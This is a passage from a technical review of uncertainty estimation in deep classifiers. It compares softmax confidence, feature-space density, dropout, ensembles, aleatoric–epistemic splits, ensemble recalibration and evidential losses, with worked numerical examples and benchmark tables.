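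Pearce and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights is lowest when the class vectors have equal length and point as far apart as possible, with the features of each class packed tightly around its vector. With three classes, the vectors are 120 degrees apart. Trained networks came reasonably close to this arrangement, although the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions. Spreading the vectors evenly leaves wide gaps between classes, and any input whose features land in a gap gets low confidence.

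Deep layers also filter out unfamiliar features, because they learn to respond to the patterns that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains those patterns in the usual combinations, so its feature vector tends to be shorter and less closely aligned with any one class vector. With three evenly spread class vectors of length 1, a feature vector of length 4 in the cat direction gives a confidence of 0.995. Shortening it to length 1 lowers the confidence to 0.69. Keeping its length at 4 but pointing it midway between cat and dog lowers the confidence to 0.50.

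To test the role of the class directions, Pearce and colleagues fixed the class vectors of a small network in various arrangements and trained the layers beneath on three classes of MNIST digits. The unfamiliar images came from Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothes and shoes. Accuracy was about 99.5% with every arrangement, but the AUROC was high only when the vectors were evenly spread or when training could adjust them. One of the poor arrangements had two vectors pointing in opposite directions and the third at right angles to both. The experiment is small, but the network and the data were otherwise the same, so it shows that the arrangement itself matters.

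One test of the filtering effect used handwritten digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels. A network trained on these digits was given about 100 million random patterns, and the ones it classified with the highest confidence looked like noisy digits. In another test, adding layers raised the AUROC for separating MNIST from Fashion-MNIST even after accuracy levelled off.

This account is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Scaling up an input lengthens its feature vector, which raises the confidence, whereas an unfamiliar photograph usually has a shorter feature vector. Pearce and colleagues argue that one- and two-dimensional illustrations are misleading because they give the network no features to filter, and because the obvious way to create an outlier in them is to scale up a training example. They question whether a digit image whose brightness has been scaled up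 should count as unfamiliar. Their conclusions apply only to images that were not designed to fool the network, so they do not cover the corrected noise images.

### Extrapolation and overlap

When an unfamiliar image receives high confidence, its features may lie in a region of feature space that contained no training images but that the softmax confidently assigns to a class. Pearce and colleagues call this extrapolation. Its features may instead coincide with those of training images, which they call overlap. In one example, they trained a network on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots, and it consistently classified handwritten digits as ankle boots with high confidence.

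To measure the harm from extrapolation and from overlap, they compared softmax entropy with a density score, which is high where many training images have similar features. Density can detect an image in an empty part of the feature space, but not one whose features coincide with those of training images. They therefore counted the AUROC gained by switching from entropy to density as the loss from extrapolation, and the gap between density's AUROC and 100% as the loss from overlap. They trained a network on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROCs in percent and losses in percentage points, and some figures differ slightly because of rounding.

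| Trained on | Softmax entropy | Density | Loss from extrapolation | Loss from overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

On average, overlap did more harm than extrapolation, contrary to the usual explanation for overconfidence. Overlap did more harm on the three collections of colour photographs, but extrapolation did more on the two collections of simple grey images. The method counts any error in the density estimate as overlap, so the last column may be too high. The extrapolation column includes losses from familiar images that are ambiguous.

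If the main problem is overlap between the features of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, better features can solve it, but no score computed from the last layer alone can. When Pearce and colleagues adapted an ImageNet-trained network to five small datasets, softmax entropy reached an average AUROC of 99.5%, though the tests were easy, such as telling flowers from satellite pictures.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

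The benchmarks so far consist mostly of clear images with one correct label. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues argue in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) that this hides a weakness of softmax entropy. If the aleatoric part of the entropy is always close to zero, a high value must come from the epistemic part. Once the familiar data contains ambiguous images, a high value may come from either part.

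To show this, they created Ambiguous-MNIST, generated digits that lie between classes, such as a shape that could be a 4 or a 9, each with several plausible labels. Dirty-MNIST mixes these with ordinary digits in equal parts. A network trained on the mixture correctly gives the ambiguous digits high entropy, but this makes them hard to distinguish from Fashion-MNIST pictures, which also have high entropy. Softmax scored an AUROC of about 84% at separating Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, compared with about 94% when Pearce and colleagues used ordinary MNIST.

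Mukhoti and colleagues also apply the entropy identity to several networks, taking the average entropy of the individual networks as the aleatoric part. Suppose two networks both give cat and dog 0.5 each for a blurred animal, but for a cactus one is certain of cat and the other of dog. The averaged prediction is 0.5 for each class on both inputs, with an entropy of 1 bit. That entropy is all aleatoric for the blurred animal and all mutual information for the cactus. Either network alone has an entropy of 1 bit for the blurred animal and zero for the cactus, so ranking inputs by its entropy would make the cactus, the unfamiliar input, look safer.

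If two inputs have the same total entropy, at least one of the networks must give a lower entropy to the input with more mutual information than to the other input. A user with only one network does not know whether that network does this.

Pearce and colleagues accept both points but consider them less damaging. They note that even on Dirty-MNIST, an AUROC of 84% is well above chance. They also expect the average entropy of single networks to rise on unfamiliar data, even though it varies more between networks. This is consistent with the argument from the identity, which compares inputs with equal total entropy, because many unfamiliar inputs have higher total entropy than most familiar ones.

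They advise checking accuracy, since a task on which a classifier reaches high accuracy can't contain much ambiguity. Low accuracy is inconclusive, because it may come from ambiguous data or from a poor model. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many real tasks resemble Dirty-MNIST, and Pearce and colleagues take no position on that.

Disagreement between networks can also fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs. In a short research note, Andreas (2021) doubts that it is generally useful for this purpose, and asks what happens as the individual networks get better at giving flat predictions for such inputs. Two networks that both gave 0.5 and 0.5 for the cactus would not disagree, and only the entropy of their predictions would indicate that the input was unfamiliar. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give flat predictions on noise images. For CIFAR-10, this training raised the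 AUROC against house numbers from 85% to 98%, but the AUROC against the similar photographs of CIFAR-100 stayed at about 85%.

### Density in feature space

Mukhoti and colleagues keep the softmax and add a second score. After training the network, they pass the training images through it once and record the final features. For each class they compute the mean μ_k and the covariance Σ_k of these features, which together define a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. The density of a new input with features h is

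q(h) = π₁ N(h; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(h; μ_K, Σ_K)

where N is the Gaussian density and π_k is the share of training images in class k. If the density is low, they treat the input as unfamiliar and disregard the softmax. If it is high, they use the softmax entropy to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

Suppose a classifier separates cats from dogs using a single feature. Cats have values around −2 and dogs around 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the dog logit exceeds the cat logit by twice the feature value. The softmax probability of dog is 0.98 at 2 and 0.999999998 at 10. But 10 is 16 standard deviations from the average dog, so the density of the training data is lower there than at 2 by a factor of e¹²⁸. The softmax probability depends on how far the input is from the boundary between the classes, not on whether any training images were nearby.

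Mukhoti and colleagues advise against replacing the softmax with class probabilities computed from the Gaussians, because the Gaussians that best describe the features do not generally give calibrated probabilities.

Density fails if the network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones, which is the overlap that Pearce and colleagues measured. Mukhoti and colleagues try to prevent it by keeping distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. For any two inputs, they want

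K_L × (distance between inputs) ≤ (distance between features) ≤ K_U × (distance between inputs)

The lower bound stops different inputs from merging, and the upper bound stops small changes from having large effects. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances, encourage both properties. In distinguishing Dirty-MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, a network with both features reached an AUROC of 99.9% using density, while two older designs without them reached 71% and 89%.

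The gains were smaller on standard benchmarks. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, density raised the AUROC against house numbers from 94.4% to 97.9%, and against CIFAR-100 from 89.4% to 91.3%. An ensemble of five networks scored 97.7% and 92.1%. These improvements fall within the range of 1 to 5 points that Pearce and colleagues reported. On ImageNet-O, softmax entropy scored about 50%, no better than chance, and density scored between 52% and 63%, depending on the network. The images in ImageNet-O were selected because an earlier network classified them with high confidence, so a poor result for softmax was to be expected.

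Density does not estimate the epistemic variance either. It measures how familiar an input is, so it does not show whether a probability of 0.67 could be off by 0.05 or by 0.4. It can also be high where the variance is large. In the earlier case of clear X-rays that a model cannot tell apart, the features lie close together, so the density is high even though the forecast of 0.5 is as far off as it can be.

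### Plain confidence in the benchmarks of 2026

Researchers still compare new detectors with softmax confidence. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares many scores on networks trained on ImageNet, using five collections of unfamiliar images. The table shows AUROCs in percent for four of the scores. Energy is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits, so it keeps the logits' overall level, which softmax discards. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the score. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class mean, relative to the spread of the training features, and is closely related to the Gaussian density.

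| Score | SSB-hard | iNaturalist | Textures | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72.1 | 88.4 | 82.4 | 81.6 |
| Energy | 72.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 | 84.0 |
| ReAct | 73.0 | 96.3 | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48.5 | 63.7 | 89.8 | 66.7 |

On average, softmax confidence does clearly worse than better scores such as ReAct. Almost all of the difference comes from images that are easy to tell apart from ImageNet, such as textures and iNaturalist plants. On SSB-hard, whose objects resemble the ImageNet classes, ReAct beats softmax confidence by only one point.

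*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a harder test, whose unfamiliar images come from ImageNet's own validation set and resemble the familiar ones. Plain confidence scored between 71.7% and 75.7% on eight networks, and energy did worse on five of them. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, all 21 scores accepted at least 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones on every network. The network that did best on other collections accepted 21.2% of unfamiliar images there on average, but 65.0% on this test.

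Studies disagree about whether distances in feature space are a reliable alternative. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a version of the Mahalanobis distance performed best or came within 2.3 points of the best score on every network. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) also describes distance-based scores as more stable across architectures and training methods. But *CORE* (2026) found that, in its benchmarks, feature-based scores varied most between convolutional networks and transformers, while output-based scores were the most consistent.

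The studies may disagree partly because they used different versions of the distance. *MahaVar* (2026) describes one correction that compares each distance with the distance to the training data as a whole, and another that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length. In the ImageNet comparison above, the first correction raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 66.7% to 82.6%.

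Softmax confidence does worst when a network has learned only a narrow subject. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested networks trained on a single domain, such as types of rock or kinds of rubbish. For rocks, the average AUROC was 56% with softmax confidence, close to chance, and 78% with the Mahalanobis distance. For rubbish, the figures were 78% and 93%. This fits the filtering account, because a network that needs few features to separate its classes has fewer for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For medical images of the colon, however, softmax confidence reached 98%, so it doesn't always fail on narrow subjects.

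*VOLTA* (2026) cites earlier work in which many of the methods that detected unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence were worse than it at separating right from wrong answers on familiar inputs.

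## Measuring uncertainty by the disagreement of many models

Confidence and feature density can both rank inputs, but neither estimates how far off a predicted probability may be. Bayesian methods try to estimate this by keeping many models that fit the training data instead of one, and using the spread of their predictions as an estimate of the epistemic variance. If the models all give a photograph about the same probability of showing a cat, the training data largely determine that probability. The spread is wide when the data are consistent with very different probabilities.

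### Plug-in and averaged probabilities

Ordinary training ends with one setting of a network's weights, although many other settings would fit the data about as well. A Bayesian starts from a prior distribution, which states how plausible each setting is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that the setting gives to the observed labels. Rescaled to sum to one, the result is the posterior distribution p(w | D), where w is a setting of the weights and D is the training data. The averaged probability of outcome y for input x is

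p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

In practice, one draws M parameter settings from the posterior, or from a substitute for it, and averages their softmax outputs. The plug-in probability uses a single setting.

The two can be far apart. Take a yes/no question and fix the logit of "no" at zero, so that the probability of "yes" depends on one logit z and equals 1/(1 + e^−z). A trained network with z = 4 gives a plug-in probability of 0.98. Suppose that the logits of all the plausible models follow a bell curve with mean 4 and standard deviation 6. About a quarter of the models then have a negative logit and favour "no". An approximation by the physicist David MacKay gives the averaged probability for a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

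averaged probability ≈ 1/(1 + e^−κμ), with κ = 1/√(1 + πσ²/8)

Here κ is 0.257, so the averaged probability is about 0.74, which corresponds to a logit of 1.03. If the standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 6, the averaged probability would be 0.98. The plug-in probability is 0.98 in both cases. Averaging can therefore change how inputs rank by confidence, which temperature scaling of a yes/no classifier cannot do.

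Gal and Ghahramani's sketch shows this effect as curves that fan out away from the data. The effect also bears on Hein and colleagues' theorem about scaled-up inputs. Far from the data, a ReLU network's logits are αVx + a, so if plausible models disagree about V, both the mean and the spread of the logits grow with α. With a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 60, the plug-in probability is practically 1, but the averaged probability is 0.74.

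The averaged probability is a better forecast in this example, but it doesn't show how much the models disagree. About 0.14 of its total variance of 0.19 comes from differences between models, and calculating that part requires the individual probabilities.

### Dropout and ensembles

Exact averaging over the posterior of a large network is infeasible, so researchers get several models in ways that need less computation. Gal and Ghahramani's method reuses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step. Normally, the trained network makes predictions with all its units on and its weights scaled to compensate, but Gal and Ghahramani keep switching units off at random. They run the same input through the network many times, with a new random selection each time, and take the mean of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as a measure of model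 uncertainty. The method needs no retraining, and the runs can be done in parallel.

The justification is that each selection of units defines a slightly different network, so dropout defines a probability distribution over networks. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. They tested the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the last measurement, an ordinary dropout network confidently predicted a nonsensical value. With dropout left on during prediction, the value was still nonsensical, but its uncertainty was large.

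An ensemble takes more computation but less theory. It averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call ensembles a de facto gold standard and note that the computation needed for training usually limits them to five to ten members.

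### Reading two numbers from the spread

Suppose two ensembles of five networks each give an average probability of 0.6 that a photograph shows a cat. Every member of the first ensemble gives 0.6, while the members of the second give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The variance and entropy identities from the earlier section apply if we treat the members' probabilities as the possible values of the true probability. Each pair below lists the aleatoric part first.

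| Members' probabilities | Average | Variance | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 + 0 | 0.97 + 0 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.16 + 0.08 | 0.68 + 0.29 |

The 0.29 bits are the mutual information. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used a split of this kind to find informative points to label, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) still describes the entropy version as popular. A single network has no spread of predictions across models, so its epistemic uncertainty under this scheme is zero. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) remarks that such a learner only "pretends" to know the distribution precisely.

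Five members are also a small sample of the networks that training could have produced. On average, the variance of five values around their own mean is four-fifths of the variance of the population they come from. Correcting for this would raise the epistemic variance of the second ensemble from 0.08 to 0.10. The correction assumes that the population of trained networks is the right one to measure, and most of the criticism concerns that assumption.

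### Dropout's spread and the amount of data

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as relevant data accumulate, but Ian Osband objected at a workshop in 2016 that the spread from dropout need not. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) show in a lemma that duplicating the whole training set any number of times does not change the dropout distribution that minimises the average loss. An agent that relies on this distribution therefore cannot distinguish seeing something once from seeing it a thousand times. They call the lemma somewhat contrived, but it isolates the problem, which is that the user fixes the dropout rate without regard to the data.

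Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's 2016 calculation for the simplest possible network, which adds up K units, each with weight w. Dropout switches each unit off with probability r. If the training targets have mean ȳ, the weight that minimises squared error is

w = ȳ / (K(1 − r) + r)

and the variance of the output across random selections is K r (1 − r) w². Neither the number of examples nor the noise in them appears in this formula. The table applies it to a network with 500 units and targets that average 10, and compares it with the variance of a plain average of the targets, which is the noise variance divided by the number of examples.

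| Examples | Standard deviation of the noise | Variance of a plain average | Dropout variance, r = 0.2 | Dropout variance, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3,200 | 10 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

At a rate of 0.2, dropout's variance is about 160 times too large in the first row, roughly right by luck in the middle row, and about 60 times too small in the last. Verdoja and Kyrki trained networks on the first two datasets and measured variances of 0.058 and 0.076 at that rate, close to the formula's values.

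The formula also makes the variance proportional to the square of the target, so a network that predicts 20 would appear four times as uncertain as one that predicts 10. Verdoja and Kyrki saw similar scaling in a larger nonlinear network. When they added a constant to that network's last layer and trained the network on noisy data with a flat average, the weights went to zero and the constant alone produced the prediction, so the dropout variance vanished. They recommend tuning the dropout rate to the data and, where outputs vary widely in size, using dropout only in the inner layers.

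Gal had already accepted that the dropout rate has to fall as the data grow. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) lets training choose the rate. Its objective adds to the average loss a penalty divided by the number of examples N. Part of the penalty pushes rates toward 0.5, where the random selections vary most. As N grows, the penalty counts for less, and training lowers the rates to fit the data better. Because one cannot differentiate through dropout's on-off switches, the paper replaces them with continuous values that lie mostly near 0 or 1.

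They tested this on data from a straight line plus noise with standard deviation 1, using between 10 and 10,000 examples. The epistemic estimate fell as the data grew, and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. The learned rates started near 0.5 and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 at 10,000 examples. This answers the objection that the spread ignores the amount of data, but it doesn't show whether the spread is the right size. Osband and colleagues note that the method has no guarantee of how quickly it approaches the exact Bayesian answer.

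Other critics think that no choice of dropout rate would be enough. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that a dropout distribution has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one, because each weight is either present or absent. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* similarly criticizes dropout with a learned rate because it still uses one rate for a whole layer, while a fuller approximation would have a distribution for each weight.

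Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared where the spread of predictions is large and where it is small. They fitted a wavy curve to 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle of the data. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout gave nearly the same spread everywhere. In a two-dimensional version, dropout's predictions in the empty region were badly wrong, with no rise in variance. These are small regression problems with one fixed dropout rate, and they want more experiments before anyone rejects the method. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts gave a profile much closer to the Bayesian ones, because the networks differed most where data were scarce, which favours ensembles.

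### Errors that every member shares

Ensembles can also miss errors that all their members share. Suppose a quantity has a noise variance of 1, and every member of an ensemble predicts a mean 3 units too low, because the penalties that keep networks from fitting noise have also smoothed away a real bump in the curve. Each member also learns a noise variance, which settles near its typical squared error, 1 + 3² = 10. The members agree, so the spread of their predicted means is about zero. The ensemble's estimates are therefore an aleatoric variance of about 10 and an epistemic variance of about 0, when the right figures are 1 and 9.

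Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that every method based on spread has this flaw, because an error shared by all the models, or bias, does not show up in the spread. They trained an ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, where the networks had failed to learn the oscillations, the ensemble's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was too high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low. A user relying on these estimates would conclude that more data could not help in the region where it would help most. The total in the example above is still correct, so the error matters only to someone who needs the two parts separately.

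The same thing happens in classification. Every member of the ensemble gives 0.5 for the clear X-rays that a model cannot tell apart. Because the members agree, the uncertainty looks like pure ambiguity, although the epistemic variance is as large as it can be.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that the spread captures only some of the reasons a trained model might have come out differently. The result depends on chance in the training procedure, such as the starting weights, and on chance in the data, since a different sample would have led to a different model. An ordinary ensemble trains all its members on the same sample, so its spread reflects only chance in the training procedure.

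The table-measuring example from the first section shows how large the omission can be. If each member of an ensemble estimates the table's length by averaging the same 10 readings, they all get the same answer whatever their random seeds, so the spread is zero. But the variance of that answer around the true length is 10 square millimetres.

To measure both sources, Jiménez and colleagues trained networks on 20 separately drawn datasets with 10 random starts each, and used the spread of all 200 networks as a reference. An ensemble of 10 networks trained on a single dataset had a clearly smaller spread. Training each network on a random resample of the data (the bootstrap) adds some of the missing variance, but the estimate still fell short of the reference, as did the estimates from every other method they tried.

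They therefore advise users to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that better information could remove, and to look for bias separately on held-out data. Treating the estimates as lower bounds suits ensembles better than dropout with a fixed rate, whose variance was far too large in the first row of the table above. Held-out data can show that predictions are wrong by more than they should be, but with one label per input it cannot show whether noise or bias is responsible. Johnson and colleagues had many labels per photograph and found that the variance of ensembles was smaller than the actual error, as the next section describes.

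Osband and colleagues identify another way in which ensemble members can agree without good reason. If a learning agent has never received a reward, all the members of its ensemble may predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. To prevent this, the researchers add to each member a second network with random weights that stay fixed during training. The trainable network learns to cancel the random one where there are data but not necessarily elsewhere, so the members disagree away from the data. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure reproduces the Bayesian posterior exactly if some noise is also added to the training targets. For deep networks there is no such guarantee, and the user has to decide how large the random functions should be, which is an assumption about how much the answer could vary where there are no data.

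### Conflict and ignorance

Even with the right set of models, researchers disagree about how to turn their spread into one number. Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict between models rather than ignorance. Their main example compares two people's beliefs about a coin. Someone who considers every bias equally likely seems to know nothing, while someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails knows a good deal. Yet the mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first person and 1 bit for the second. Similarly, an ensemble whose five members predict probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 has a mutual information of 0.29 bits, while one with three members at 1 and two at 0, which has the same average, has 0.97 bits.

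They also object to adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If the two have the same scale, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, although the outcome may well be partly random. For the person who knows nothing about the coin, the entropy split gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, but the coin might have two heads and no randomness. The 0.72 is an average over that person's beliefs, and is a poor guide to how random the coin is.

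Wimmer and colleagues accept that the formulas are correct, so the disagreement is over what epistemic uncertainty should mean. Under the definition based on expected loss, 0.28 bits is how much the forecast would improve, on average, if the person learned the coin's true bias. The improvement is modest because most biased coins remain hard to predict even when their bias is known. Learning the trick coin's bias would remove all the uncertainty. These figures are therefore suitable for measuring how much there is to gain, but not how little the model knows. Replacing entropy with variance does not fix this, since the epistemic variance is also lower for the coin of unknown bias (0.083) than for the trick coin (0.25).

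Their experiments also suggest that these estimates can be unreliable in practice. They tested ensembles of ten networks, and another method that samples models around one trained network, while increasing the training data from 1% to 100% of two image collections. True aleatoric uncertainty doesn't depend on the amount of training data, but the estimate of it started high and fell in three out of four cases. They then shrank the images, in some tests to 3 by 3 pixels or fewer. Accuracy fell sharply and the aleatoric estimate rose, as it should, but the epistemic estimate mostly stayed low and flat.

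When networks trained on rectangles were tested on irregular polygons, the ensemble's estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both rose. The other method attributed almost all of the increase to epistemic uncertainty and reported about five times as much total uncertainty as the ensemble.

### Why the two estimates are entangled

Jiménez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the two estimates were highly correlated. If the split worked as intended, they would often move independently. They are correlated partly because every member gives a probability close to 1 on a clear photograph, so both estimates are close to zero, while a difficult photograph tends to raise both. A score that mostly reflects how difficult the photograph is adds little to the softmax output.

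The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on how sharp the individual members' predictions are. Wimmer and colleagues found that aleatoric estimates fell considerably when they gave each member more capacity. The five-member ensemble shows how this can happen. Doubling every member's logits, as overtraining might do, turns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 into 0.06, 0.31, 0.69, 0.94 and 1.0. The average is still 0.6 and the total variance is still 0.24, but the aleatoric part falls from 0.16 to 0.11 and the epistemic part rises from 0.08 to 0.13. More than half of the uncertainty is now epistemic, although only the scale of the logits has changed. The photograph's label could not show which split is closer to the truth, because the averaged probability is the same in both cases.

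Spread can still be useful for ranking inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared many methods on networks trained on ImageNet. Ensembles and several methods that represent uncertainty as a set of probabilities clearly beat a single network at detecting images very unlike the training data. Evidential methods were among the worst. They train one network to output a distribution over probabilities, and so try to learn the spread directly from single labels. These results do not show that the spread has the right size. As Jiménez and colleagues point out, a method may detect unfamiliar images well for reasons unrelated to whether it splits uncertainty faithfully.

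### Recalibrating the spread

If the two parts can be wrong in opposite directions, one correction for both cannot repair them. An ensemble may give probabilities that are too cautious on familiar inputs and members that agree too much on unfamiliar ones. Raising the temperature makes the first problem worse, and lowering it makes the second worse. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, use two constants. The first, c₁, is an ordinary temperature that divides all the logits. The second, c₂, stretches or shrinks the distance of each member's logits from the ensemble's mean. If f_m is the list of logits of member m and f̄ is the mean over all M members, the new averaged probability is

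(1/M) Σ softmax( ((1 − c₂) f̄ + c₂ f_m) / c₁ )

Suppose an ensemble has two members, again with a single logit for "yes". Their logits are 2.1 and 1.9 for a familiar input, and 4 and 0 for an unfamiliar one. The averaged probabilities are 0.88 for the familiar input and 0.74 for the unfamiliar one. Setting c₂ to 3 and leaving c₁ at 1 changes the logits to 2.3 and 1.7 for the familiar input, and to 8 and −4 for the unfamiliar one. The averaged probability stays at 0.88 for the familiar input and falls to 0.51 for the unfamiliar one. A single temperature high enough to lower the unfamiliar input to 0.51 would also lower the familiar one to about 0.51.

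Heiss and colleagues choose the two constants by minimising the cross-entropy loss on held-out labelled data, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor. They tested the method on image classifiers and on ensembles of language models fine-tuned for six text classification tasks, using either the full training set or a tenth of it. It lowered the loss by up to 15% compared with the best existing calibration methods. Five recalibrated members often did better than 50 members with ordinary temperature scaling, and needed about a tenth of the computation to run.

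The recalibrated estimates also behaved more in line with the theory. With 50 members, the epistemic estimate was substantially lower on all six tasks when the networks were trained on the full training set, and the aleatoric estimate did not fall systematically. Wimmer and colleagues had looked for this pattern and mostly failed to find it. Heiss and colleagues caution that the calibration sets were rather large and that it is not yet clear how to compare the size of the estimates between datasets.

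Multiplying the members' disagreement by c₂ has no effect where they agree, so an error they all share still goes undetected. The loss depends only on the averaged probability, so a larger spread lowers it only when the average forecast on the held-out data improves. That improvement is indirect evidence that the spread is better. Confirming that an epistemic variance of 0.08 is correct requires more than one label for the same input.

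## Learning the missing variance from repeated labels

Evidential deep learning avoids the extra computation of an ensemble by training one network, with a single label per input, to output the spread directly. For a yes/no question, the network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, instead of one probability. These define a Beta distribution over the possible values of that probability. Its mean m is α/(α + β), and its variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1).

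Outputs of 6 and 4 give a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.022. Outputs of 60 and 40 give the same mean but a variance of only 0.002. The hope is that training will produce a large total where the network has learned from many similar examples and a small one where it has learned from few. (With more than two classes, a Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the Beta.)

### Losses that do not reward an accurate spread

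Whether this works depends on the loss. One common choice computes the loss of every probability θ in the distribution against the label y and takes the average. With squared error, the average is

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + v

where v is the variance of the distribution. The variance adds the same amount to the loss whatever the label is, so the lowest loss always has v = 0. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that the same happens with any convex loss, including cross-entropy. In their example of a tossed coin, the best output puts all its weight on the observed share of heads, however few tosses there have been. Another choice, the loss of the mean alone, does not contain the variance and so leaves it arbitrary.

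Evidential methods therefore add a penalty for narrow distributions, usually λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. With cross-entropy averaged over the distribution, we can work out the best output exactly. If the true probability is p, it is a Beta distribution with

α = 1 + p/λ and β = 1 + (1 − p)/λ

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula because the loss includes the penalty once for each example. For a true probability of 0.5, the spread depends only on λ.

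| λ | α and β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0.05 |

The choice of λ therefore determines how uncertain the network appears. In a simulation with ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues found that the best distribution was a single point when λ was 0.00001 and almost uniform when λ was 10.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that probably no other loss would solve the problem. Two forecasters illustrate the main reason. One believes that a coin is fair, and the other believes that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal chances. Any distribution they announce has the same expected loss for both, half its loss on heads plus half its loss on tails, so no loss can make honesty the single best choice for each of them.

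Their formal theorem is stronger than this, giving conditions under which no loss makes an honest announcement even tie for best. That is too strong, because squared error applied to the mean meets one set of those conditions and makes an honest announcement tie for best with every other announcement that has the same mean. But a tie gives no incentive to be honest about the spread, so the practical conclusion stands.

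Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential networks with a standard that does not depend on λ. They drew 100 training sets from the same simulated source, trained an ordinary network on each, and took the spread of the 100 predictions as the spread that an evidential network should output. The training sets had 100, 500 or 1,000 examples, all from the left half of the input range.

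With the loss averaged over the distribution and no penalty, the evidential network gave almost no spread. A penalty widened the spread, but it remained far from the standard, especially in the right half, where there were no data. Varying λ from 0.001 to 0.5 barely changed the gap. With the loss of the mean, 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples from different starting weights gave very different values of α and β.

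They also show that the penalty fixes the total uncertainty over the training points, and training only determines how that total is divided among them. They suggest that evidential scores have nevertheless done well at detecting unfamiliar inputs because detection only requires ranking inputs by uncertainty. The ranking is not always good, since evidential methods were among the worst in the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues.

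### A second opinion on each X-ray

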